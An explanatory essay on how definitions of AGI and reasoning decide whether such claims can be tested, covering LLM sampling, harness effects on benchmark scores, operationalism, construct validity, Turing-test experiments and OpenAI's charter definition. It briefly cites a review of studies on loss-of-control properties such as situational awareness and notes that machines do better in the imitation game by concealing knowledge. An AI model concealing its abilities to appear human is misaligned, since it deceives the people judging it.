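# How definitions of AGI and machine reasoning determine whether such claims can be tested

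## What can be observed of a language model, and what is inferred?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. People who argue about AGI today mostly have language models in mind, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and generates text by choosing one piece after another.

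People often claim that a language model "is AGI" or that it "reasons", and others deny both, often with the same test results in front of them. Both sides can observe only text, scores, bills and sometimes enormous tables of numbers, and they infer from these whether the model is AGI or reasons. To judge such inferences, readers need a rough idea of what happens when a model answers a question and how much of that an outsider can inspect.

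### How a language model produces text

Text enters the model as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word or a single character. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a primer for researchers, puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's numbers according to the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, "The study found that" might be followed by "participants" with a probability of 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens.

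A much simpler step then picks one token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to throwing a dart at pieces of different lengths, where a longer piece is a more probable token. One can also skip the dart and always take the longest piece, but the text then turns flat and tends to fall into loops. Or one can throw away all but the *k* longest pieces first, which removes the many odd tokens that are each improbable and together not so improbable. The most common adjustment is temperature, written *T*, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

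$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

before the throw. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the lead of "participants" over "women" grows from 4:3 to 16:9, and at *T* = 2 it shrinks to about 1.15:1. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again, until a special end token comes up or the text reaches a length limit.

A language model's answer is sampled at random from a distribution of possible answers, so an unchanged model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday.

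The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, an algorithm slightly changes the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions with good responses and on human judgments about which of several responses is better.

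### What long chains of thought changed

Early language models did badly on problems with several steps, and Barolo gives an architectural reason. A model has a fixed number of layers (126 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), so if the answer has to come in the first token or two, the model must do all the work in one or two passes through those layers. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, allows more computation because each extra token adds another pass. The model also takes the text so far as input, so it can use that text as scratch paper.

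Researchers first got models to produce chains of thought by putting worked examples into the question. Later, developers trained for them with reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of its training. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its experimental model R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to copy. Fixed rules rewarded it for a final answer that matched the key, or code that ran correctly, and for using the right format. Its chains were hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company therefore trained the finished model first on thousands of examples of more conversational thinking, then alternated between reinforcement learning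 and training on selected examples.

The rules for R1-Zero checked the answer and the format, but not whether the steps leading to the answer were valid.

The effect on scores was large. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported on o1, the company's first model of this kind, using the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. The older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. (An appendix to the same announcement gives GPT-4o 9.3% for single attempts, without explaining the difference.)

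### The product around the model

People rarely use a language model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, combines a model with standing instructions, safety filters, some memory of earlier chats, and tools. A model alone cannot look up today's weather in Vienna, but it can produce a line of text that names a weather function and the city. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write its answer.

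The harness is the software around the model in a test. It determines what input the model receives, what carries over from earlier steps and which tools are available. It can change a score substantially. On AIME problems, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most frequent of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also entered a version with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored in the 49th percentile with the 50 submissions per problem that the contest allows. With 10,000, it would have scored above the gold-medal threshold.

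Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that rival developers cannot use, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness.

There may be no answer to which of these scores is the model's "real" one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At the least, a score without a description of the harness is an incomplete observation.

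### What outsiders can and cannot see

How much anyone can observe depends on what the developer releases. With a closed model, users send text in and get text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model. A few projects, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, release the training data as well.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
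|---|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Success rate over repeated runs | yes | yes | yes |
| Time, cost and number of tokens | yes | yes | yes |
| Token probabilities | only if the developer's interface returns them | yes | yes |
| Full chain of thought | sometimes only a summary | yes | yes |
| Weights and activations | no | yes | yes |
| Training data | usually an outline | usually an outline | yes |
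| Standing instructions and other settings | often no | the user sets them | the user sets them |

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. A researcher who has the weights can record all of them and change some to see how the output changes, which a user of a closed model cannot do. But the recording contains only numbers, so the claim that a pattern among them amounts to reasoning is an inference that someone has to argue for.

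Even simple measurements such as success rate and cost can mislead. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeating a task can give "wildly different results", especially when the task has many steps, so a success rate needs to be based on multiple runs. Cost depends on prices as well as on the model. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on general intelligence evaluations but cost about 75% more per task, because OpenAI had raised its price per token.

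The biggest obstacle to judging whether a model reasons is that outsiders usually cannot inspect its training data. If the data included a test question or a close variant, a correct answer may reflect little more than memorization. Developers of closed models usually disclose the data's cutoff date, rough quantity and main sources, but not its detailed composition. Open-weight models usually have the same problem, because most developers who publish weights do not publish the data.

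OpenAI chose to show o1 users a model-written summary instead of the raw chain of thought. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor chains of thought that training had not made presentable to the public. It acknowledged that this decision had disadvantages. Even the raw chain would not establish how the model reached its answer, because the chain is also an output. OpenAI described it as a way to read the model's mind, but only "assuming it is faithful and legible".

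A published score does not show how many configurations the developer tried before reporting it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, raised this complaint about the Astra launch, where the published ARC-AGI-3 score was 99.9% but an advance draft for journalists had listed it as 98.6%. They suspected that the developer had run the test repeatedly with slightly different prompts, harnesses or amounts of computing power. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they are right.

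### Where the term AGI came from

The table has no row for "is AGI" or "reasons". Both name what psychologists call a construct, a property that people infer from several kinds of observation because they can't observe it directly. Intelligence is the classic example. Reasoning has a long history in logic and psychology, but AGI is a newer term, and its history helps explain why it is so hard to define.

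The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud was worried about arms races between fully automated military powers, and used the term for the software that would run them. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They did not have to be "conscious" or have any other competence that the job did not require.

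The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001.) Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He was not very fond of the term even when he adopted it, since he notes that no real system is totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined.

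The book's definition, as the DeepMind paper quotes it, requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. A system that could run a factory or plan a battle without self-understanding might meet Gubrud's definition but would not meet the book's, so the same machine could count as AGI under one founding definition and not the other.

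Since then the usage has become looser. People now use "AGI" as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, adds that many conflate generality with superhuman performance, although a system can be superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator, or general but barely articulate, like the first large language models. Musser writes that some older definitions of AGI were met several years ago, while others require faculties that today's systems still lack. Statements that AGI may have arrived, such as OpenAI's in September 2026, are made amid these conflicting definitions. Below, "AGI" without further qualification has only the loose sense of AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, which is too vague to test.

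### Nine puzzles out of ten

Suppose someone gives a model ten logic puzzles, once each, and nine of its answers match the answer key. They have observed only how one model did on those ten puzzles, in one harness with one set of instructions.

Solving nine out of ten puzzles is weaker evidence of a model's ability on puzzles of that kind than it sounds. If the ten are a random sample, a model that solves 70% of such puzzles in the long run will still get nine or more right about 15% of the time. More runs on the same ten puzzles would help answer a different question, which is whether the model solves nine of them every time and the tenth never, or solves each of them nine times in ten. Both patterns would give an average score of 90%, but they would suggest different things about what is going on inside the model.

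Some people conclude from the nine correct answers that the model reasons. They argue that the puzzles take several steps of deduction, that blind guessing would almost never get nine right, and that the wrong answer looks like a slip a human might make. This argument assumes that only deduction could produce nine correct answers.

Others conclude that the model recalls the answers. They argue that the internet is full of logic puzzles, so the training data presumably contained these ones or near copies, and that the model failed on the tenth because that one was unfamiliar. This could well be true, but it depends on what the training data contained, which outsiders cannot check for a closed model.

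Some conclude that the model is AGI, or nearly. They say most people would solve perhaps six of these puzzles, so the model is above human level. This conclusion rests on further assumptions. To support it, someone would have to give the same puzzles to people under the same conditions, and then explain why success at logic puzzles indicates broad ability.

Whether the model reasons or recalls is at least partly an empirical question. Researchers could test it on puzzles written after its training data ends, or on old puzzles with the details changed, and a model that only recalls should do worse on these. More puzzles can't establish that the model is AGI until supporters of that conclusion say what would count as AGI. They need an operational definition, which specifies a procedure for deciding whether a term applies.

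It is easy to define a modest term by a test. For example, we could say that a model "solves puzzles of this kind" if it gets at least 90 of 100 newly written ones right, with one attempt at each and no tools. Anyone could run that test and report a yes or a no, and two people who disagreed about everything else would have to accept the result. They could still disagree about whether a yes also shows that the model reasons.

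## What makes a claim about intelligence testable?

A claim is testable if someone can name in advance an obtainable observation that would count against it. The claim that a model "solves puzzles of this kind" sets a standard of 90 out of 100 new puzzles, so everyone knows beforehand that solving 89 or fewer would count against it. Few people who make claims about AGI word them this way.

### The logical form of AGI claims

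A single task that humans can do and a model can't is enough to refute the claim that "this model can do every cognitive task that a human can". No finite number of successes proves it, because the next task might be the exception. In principle this makes it a bold claim that is easy to test, but the word "can" is imprecise. A language model samples its answers, so one wrong answer doesn't show that it can't do the task, and people also make mistakes on tasks they can do. The claim has to specify a success rate, such as 80% of attempts, before any task can be a clear counterexample. "A human" is unclear too. It may mean any human, in which case the model has to match both the best tax lawyer and the best poet, or it may mean a typical human, who can't do either job.

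A single failure does not disprove the claim that a model "outperforms humans at most tasks", but "most" is a proportion, so testing the claim requires a set of tasks that someone can count. A model that translates between 100 languages performs 9,900 tasks if each direction between two languages counts separately, but only one if translation counts as a single task. Two people who agree about what the model does might therefore disagree about whether the claim is true, because translation alone might be enough to make it true for the person who counts each direction.

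Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that such claims are undefined, rather than false, until someone fills in the parameters. Majumdar writes the claim as

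$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

where $A$ is the system, $\mathcal{T}$ the family of tasks, $\mu$ the weight that each task gets, $\Pi$ the measure of performance and $B$ the budget of time, computing power and tools. One possible score is the average performance on a task $\tau$ drawn at random according to the weights:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

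Suppose a system scores 0.9 on every short written task and 0.2 on every task that takes a month. If nine tasks in ten are short, its average is 0.83. If half are short, its average is 0.55. If the threshold for AGI is 0.7, the system qualifies on the first mixture of tasks but not on the second. Majumdar also defines a stricter score, the highest level the system reaches on at least a chosen share of the tasks. If that share is 80%, the system scores 0.9 on the first mixture and 0.2 on the second.

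Majumdar also shows that arbitrarily small changes in the mixture of tasks can destroy the AGI property. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because if performance runs from 0 to 1 and the score is the average, moving 1% of the weight to other tasks changes the score by at most 0.01. The verdict therefore flips only for systems near the threshold. Another result is that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI for every possible system. Testers rarely need such a procedure, since they need evidence about a particular system, and they can get it, with a margin of error, from a random sample of tasks.

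The claim that a model "has real understanding" is untestable for a different reason. Suppose Ruth believes that a model really understands chemistry and Paul believes that it only seems to. If they expect it to give the same answers to every question, no exam can show which of them is right. The claim can't be tested until someone says what we should observe if it is true. Ruth might add that a model with real understanding would notice when a question rests on a false premise, even in a branch of chemistry that its training data barely covered, and then she could turn out to be wrong. Paul may reply that this isn't what he means by understanding, but then he should name an observation of his own.

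The claim that language models can't reason, like the claim that they can, is untestable until its supporters say what they would accept as reasoning.

### Bridgman and the meaning of length

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it, a view called operationalism. He offered this as a remedy for terms that aren't tied to observations. His main example was length. To measure the length of a plot of land, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod to the mark and counts the repetitions. According to Bridgman, "length" means that procedure. He was impressed by Einstein's work, which showed that physicists had long talked about distant events being simultaneous without having a procedure for deciding whether they were.

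Nobody can lay a rod from the Earth to the Sun, so astronomers measure that distance with angles and light. By Bridgman's standard, this different set of operations defines a different concept of length. He accepted this consequence and wrote that, strictly speaking, each set of operations should have its own name. People can use one word for both because the procedures agree, within measurement error, wherever both work.

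An obvious objection to strict operationalism is that if a concept means only the procedure used to measure it, every new procedure defines a new concept. This would be unworkable for AI. Reasoning as measured by one year's mathematics exam would be a different property from reasoning as measured by the next year's, so nobody could call the newer exam a better test of reasoning. The problem is worse if an exam's answers leak into a model's training data. Most people would conclude that the exam had stopped measuring reasoning, but a strict operationalist couldn't, because they define reasoning as a high score on that exam.

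Bridgman's question, "how would you find out?", is still a good one, but no single answer to it gives the full meaning of a term.

### How psychologists test a construct

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered properties such as anxiety and intelligence, for which no single procedure is the accepted standard. On their account, such a property, or construct, gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations among constructs and between constructs and observations. A test gains credibility as its results fit the network. Researchers therefore need many results to argue for a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the intended construct, and later results can weaken their argument.

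Suppose someone writes a reasoning test for language models that consists of 100 seating puzzles ("Olga sits two places to the left of Hugo, who isn't next to Mia"). If it measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on tasks that require reasoning but look different, such as finding the faulty step in a proof or drawing up a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. Such agreement is convergent evidence. The scores should agree much less with measures of other things, such as knowledge of trivia, and a weak relation there is discriminant evidence. (These terms come from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske.)

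In a hypothetical sample of 30 models, seating scores have a correlation of 0.8 with proof checking and 0.7 with timetables, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. If they also had a correlation of 0.85 with trivia, the convergent evidence would be much weaker, because large models with a lot of training may simply be better at everything, and the seating test may be a roundabout measure of size. If the trivia correlation were 0.3, the claim about reasoning would be stronger but still unproven, since the three reasoning tasks could share something else, such as a need for long answers.

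Problems like this are common in published AI research. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might make AI systems hard to control. It assessed whether each study measured the intended property (construct validity), covered the property's full scope (content validity) and produced findings that would hold outside the experiment (external validity). No study achieved high external validity.

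One of the properties was situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge about itself. Two studies reported it, but Uuk and colleagues object that neither could separate self-knowledge from memorization. A model that correctly names its developer may only be repeating a sentence from its training data. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" for systems up to mid-2025. Stricter scoring changed the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". The verdict can therefore depend on judgment calls about validity, even when careful people follow a fixed checklist.

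### Explication, or replacing the concept

Building up a network of relations takes a long time, and people often need a usable term sooner. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described one way to get it, called explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. Scientists replaced "warm" with temperature, for example. The everyday word "fish" used to cover whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, because the animals in the narrower group have far more in common.

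Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement for a vague concept. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most uses, although it can differ in some cases, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. The rules for using it should be exact. It should be fruitful, by which he meant that people can use it to state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

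The standard of solving 90 out of 100 logic puzzles is exact and simple, but it isn't similar enough to what "reasons" ordinarily means, since people reason about much besides logic puzzles. The standard is fruitful only if passing predicts something else about the model, which is the kind of relation Cronbach and Meehl wanted.

An explication is neither true nor false, only better or worse for a purpose. A lawyer who has to decide when a contract clause about AGI takes effect needs exactness above all. A psychologist may accept a fuzzier concept if it explains more. So it isn't surprising that different replacements for "AGI" lead to different verdicts. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family that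 looks at task performance supported it. (Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other people might reach somewhat different results.)

This becomes a problem only when people forget which concept is under discussion and claim that a system meets the vague concept after showing only that it meets the exact one.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Even an exact claim rarely predicts a test result by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment can't test a single physical hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, the physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, for instance that the instruments work. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the auxiliary assumptions and $O$ is the predicted observation, then

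$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \rightarrow O$$

and if $O$ fails to occur, at least one of $H, A_1, \dots, A_n$ is false. Logic doesn't show which.

When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where such a planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about one degree of that spot. Later Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody could confirm that it existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Both of Le Verrier's explanations were legitimate when he made them, because other astronomers could check them without first settling whether Newton was right. It would have been illegitimate to defend Vulcan by claiming it was smaller and darker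 after every failed search.

The same standard works for language models. Suppose a model fails a long puzzle game, and its defenders say that it can reason but the harness deleted its notes after each move. Their explanation is plausible, since changing the harness can change a score a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. They can test it by running the game again with the notes kept and nothing else changed. If the score rises, they were right, at least about the model with its notes. If it doesn't, and they blame the instructions and then the format of the board without saying what result would change their minds, they are shielding the claim from refutation.

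Sceptics can also test their explanations for a model's success. Someone who attributes a success to contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in the training data) can search the data if the developer has released it, or write new questions of equal difficulty and predict a lower score. If the score stays the same and the sceptic still blames contamination, the sceptic is using that explanation only to protect a view from contrary evidence.

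### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is the most famous attempt to make a claim about machine intelligence testable. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges text messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing asked whether the judge would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place. He also predicted that by about 2000, judges would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. People often cite this figure as the standard for passing, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the prediction was separate from Turing's criterion.

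The game is probably closer to an explication than to operationalism, which it resembles. Turing meant a win to be good evidence of thinking, but he didn't claim that "thinking" means winning. He conceded that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and lose for that reason, so a loss would leave the matter open.

In the version of the Turing test that most people now have in mind, a person and a machine both try to convince the judge that they are human. Jones and Bergen ran this version with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, and reported the results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), after first circulating them in 2025. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose the one they thought was human.

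Some models received only a minimal instruction, which told them to convince the judge and gave some background about the game. Others also received a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison. The percentages are the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human:

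| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal instruction | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instruction | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instruction | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A model passed if judges did no better than chance at picking out the human, and both models with a persona passed in both groups. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that judges who simply guessed would also produce a rate of 50%, so a pass is only meaningful if the judges could spot a machine at all. Judges identified the human in 77% of the games with ELIZA, so they weren't merely guessing.

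Whether a model passes can depend on the pass mark. With the 70% figure from Turing's prediction, GPT-4.5 would have passed even without the persona, since judges were right in only 64% of those games. The 73% result with the persona is strange for a test of whether people can tell two things apart, because the judges did, in a sense, tell them apart but mistook the model for the human. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people also seem more human to strangers than others do, and that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human.

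### Replications and criticism

To check whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 online participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Even with three times as long, judges couldn't reliably tell GPT-5 or Llama from a person, though an hour might be enough.

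Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, blame the judges' motivation and training instead. They criticize the original five-minute study because participants switched between the roles of judge and witness and earned no bonus for correct answers. In their own experiment, they gave the small model Llama 3.2 1B a human persona. When people chatted only with the model for two minutes, 18 of 41 (44%) recognized it as a machine. When they chatted with the model and a person side by side for five minutes, after a short quiz and with a bonus for the right answer, 22 of 31 (71%) identified it.

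The format clearly can matter, but this experiment changed the time, layout and pay at once, so it can't show which of them helped. It also used a far weaker model than GPT-4.5. So did another experiment that Rahimov and colleagues describe, in which judges with unlimited time recognized the older GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases. An experiment with paid judges could settle whether motivated judges would catch the stronger models.

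Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried to make the test harder in a different way, by running it in Finnish, a language with much less training data and a wide gap between formal and everyday speech. They preregistered the prediction that judges would spot the model, ChatGPT 5.2. Their prediction was wrong. In 36 games without a time limit, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on linguistic cues, such as colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right.

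The Finnish study had only 36 games, so its margin of error is wide, and its data would also fit judges who are right about two-thirds of the time. It still bears on a suggestion Bergen made in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role instructions from the description that the human players received, so a newer model seems to have managed at least some of this.

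The result may not extend to speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken version of the test in which human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly.

### Why the pass left the original question open

These experiments answer the operational question fairly clearly. With suitable instructions, some language models can chat by text for 5 to 15 minutes without ordinary people being able to reliably pick out the human. Whether machines can think is a separate question, for reasons the results themselves suggest.

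Judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, although GPT-4o can solve some competition mathematics problems and ELIZA mostly turns the user's sentences into questions. If the score measured intelligence, GPT-4o should have won easily. The rate for GPT-4.5 doubled when it received a persona that used slang, which presumably did not double its intelligence. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the scores correlate with something else rather than with other signs of intelligence.

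The judges also tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while 61% involved small talk. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they chose a witness as human because it *didn't* know something, so a machine does better in this game if it hides what it knows. According to UC San Diego, Bergen concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

In defense of the test, Jones and Bergen reasonably argue that simple tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because a machine that wins half its games has to seem more human than half of its human rivals. Segersven and Henttonen add that fluent conversation takes more competence than the charge of mimicry implies. But the competence Segersven and Henttonen describe is social, and they treat the game as a test of whether someone can pass as a member of a group, not of a general ability to think.

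To conclude from the pass that machines can think, someone would have to show that a system can't imitate a person this well without thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that one could, using the example of an imaginary machine that only looks up stored replies. His objection is about how a system produces its answers, but the judges in these experiments saw only the answers.

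## Can AGI be tested as the ability to do human work?

Block's objection matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a machine can do a job. A shop owner whose accounts are correct may not care how the software produced them. Several definitions of AGI are likewise based on how many tasks a system does well, or how many workers it could replace, and not on what happens inside it.

The best-known definition of AGI based on human work is OpenAI's. The company's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in every version since at least March 2019.

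When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. The definition in OpenAI's charter is the obvious one to test OpenAI's claim against, but doing so requires several decisions that OpenAI left open.

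### What the charter leaves open

"Economically valuable work" presumably excludes hobbies, but it's unclear whether it includes unpaid care for a sick parent. "Outperform" is also unclear. If a system writes a slightly worse report than an analyst would, but does it in two minutes for a dollar, some people would say it outperforms the analyst and others would say it doesn't.

Another open question is whether a system must actually replace human workers to count as AGI, or only be able to do their work. In a country where the law requires notaries to be human, a system that could do everything a notary does might count as outperforming notaries by ability but not by adoption, since it would have replaced none of them.

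The plural "systems" also leaves unclear whether one system must do most of the work or a company's systems can count together. Around the time of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. According to AGI Society, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and verify it. If one system must do most of the work, the proof isn't evidence about Astra's ability to find such proofs. If a company's systems count together, the proof might be evidence that the company has AGI, but then a thousand narrow programs could together qualify too.

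### When 60% isn't "most"

Suppose an economy consists of ten tasks, for which employers pay $100 million a year in wages. A system does six of the tasks better than the people who do them now.

| Task | Wages per year | Does the system do it better? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | $12 million | yes |
| Bookkeeping | $10 million | yes |
| Answering customers' e-mails | $9 million | yes |
| Drafting contracts | $7 million | yes |
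| Translation | $4 million | yes |
| Scheduling | $3 million | yes |
| Nursing | $20 million | no |
| Building and repairs | $15 million | no |
| Teaching | $12 million | no |
| Cooking | $8 million | no |

The system outperforms humans on six of the ten tasks, but those six account for only 45% of wages. As with Majumdar's average score, the result depends on how the tasks are weighted. The system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work if every task counts equally, but not if tasks are weighted by wages.

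Wages seem the more natural measure for a definition about economic value. But someone who wants the system to meet the definition can still get that result by excluding physical work. Without nursing, building and cooking, $57 million in wages remains, and the system outperforms people at work that accounts for 79% of that amount.

### Which humans?

The comparison class is the group of humans a system is measured against. Few adults can translate a Finnish contract into Portuguese, so a system that gets half the sentences right would do better than almost all adults but much worse than professional translators.

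Majumdar argues that "human-level" can't define AGI because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because their abilities depend heavily on the task (people are bad at long calculations, for example). This is a good objection to the phrase on its own. It is less of a problem for a claim about, say, the median certified translator with a dictionary and one working day, because a tester could hire some translators and measure how well they do.

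The result of such a test may depend on whether the translators can use the system being tested. If they can, the system has to beat people who have its output as well as their own knowledge. It might never do so, even if it outperformed every translator who worked without it.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) does name a comparison class. It rates a system by how well it performs and, separately, by whether it is narrow or general, where "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These were the levels above "No AI", with the 2023 examples:

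| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
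| Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

Morris and colleagues thus rated language models "Emerging AGI" in 2023. They thought the best ones were already competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but not at most tasks. Aguilera Briones notes that "Competent AGI" is the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. The ratings cover only models available in 2023, so a 2026 model would have to be rated separately.

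This scheme also requires a general system to reach a given level on "most" cognitive tasks. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and at the 5th on the rest would be an Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues didn't supply a set of tasks. Anyone who does will need to give the same tests to many skilled people, because a sample of 100 accountants contains only about one person above the 99th percentile.

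"Levels of AGI" requires a system to show that it can do a task, but doesn't require anyone to deploy it, because law and public acceptance could hold back even a capable system. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale that runs from tool to agent.

### Jobs and coffee

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

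Doing a job acceptably is a lower standard than outperforming humans, since many employees are mediocre. But a job consists of many tasks. A receptionist answers the phone and keeps the calendar, but also notices when a visitor is about to faint. A system that could do 90% of the tasks in every job, but never the rest, would be able to do none of the jobs. How close it seemed to AGI would therefore depend on whether the test counted tasks or jobs.

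Nilsson wanted a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a collection of specialized machines. The fraction of jobs that machines can do isn't enough alone to distinguish between the two.

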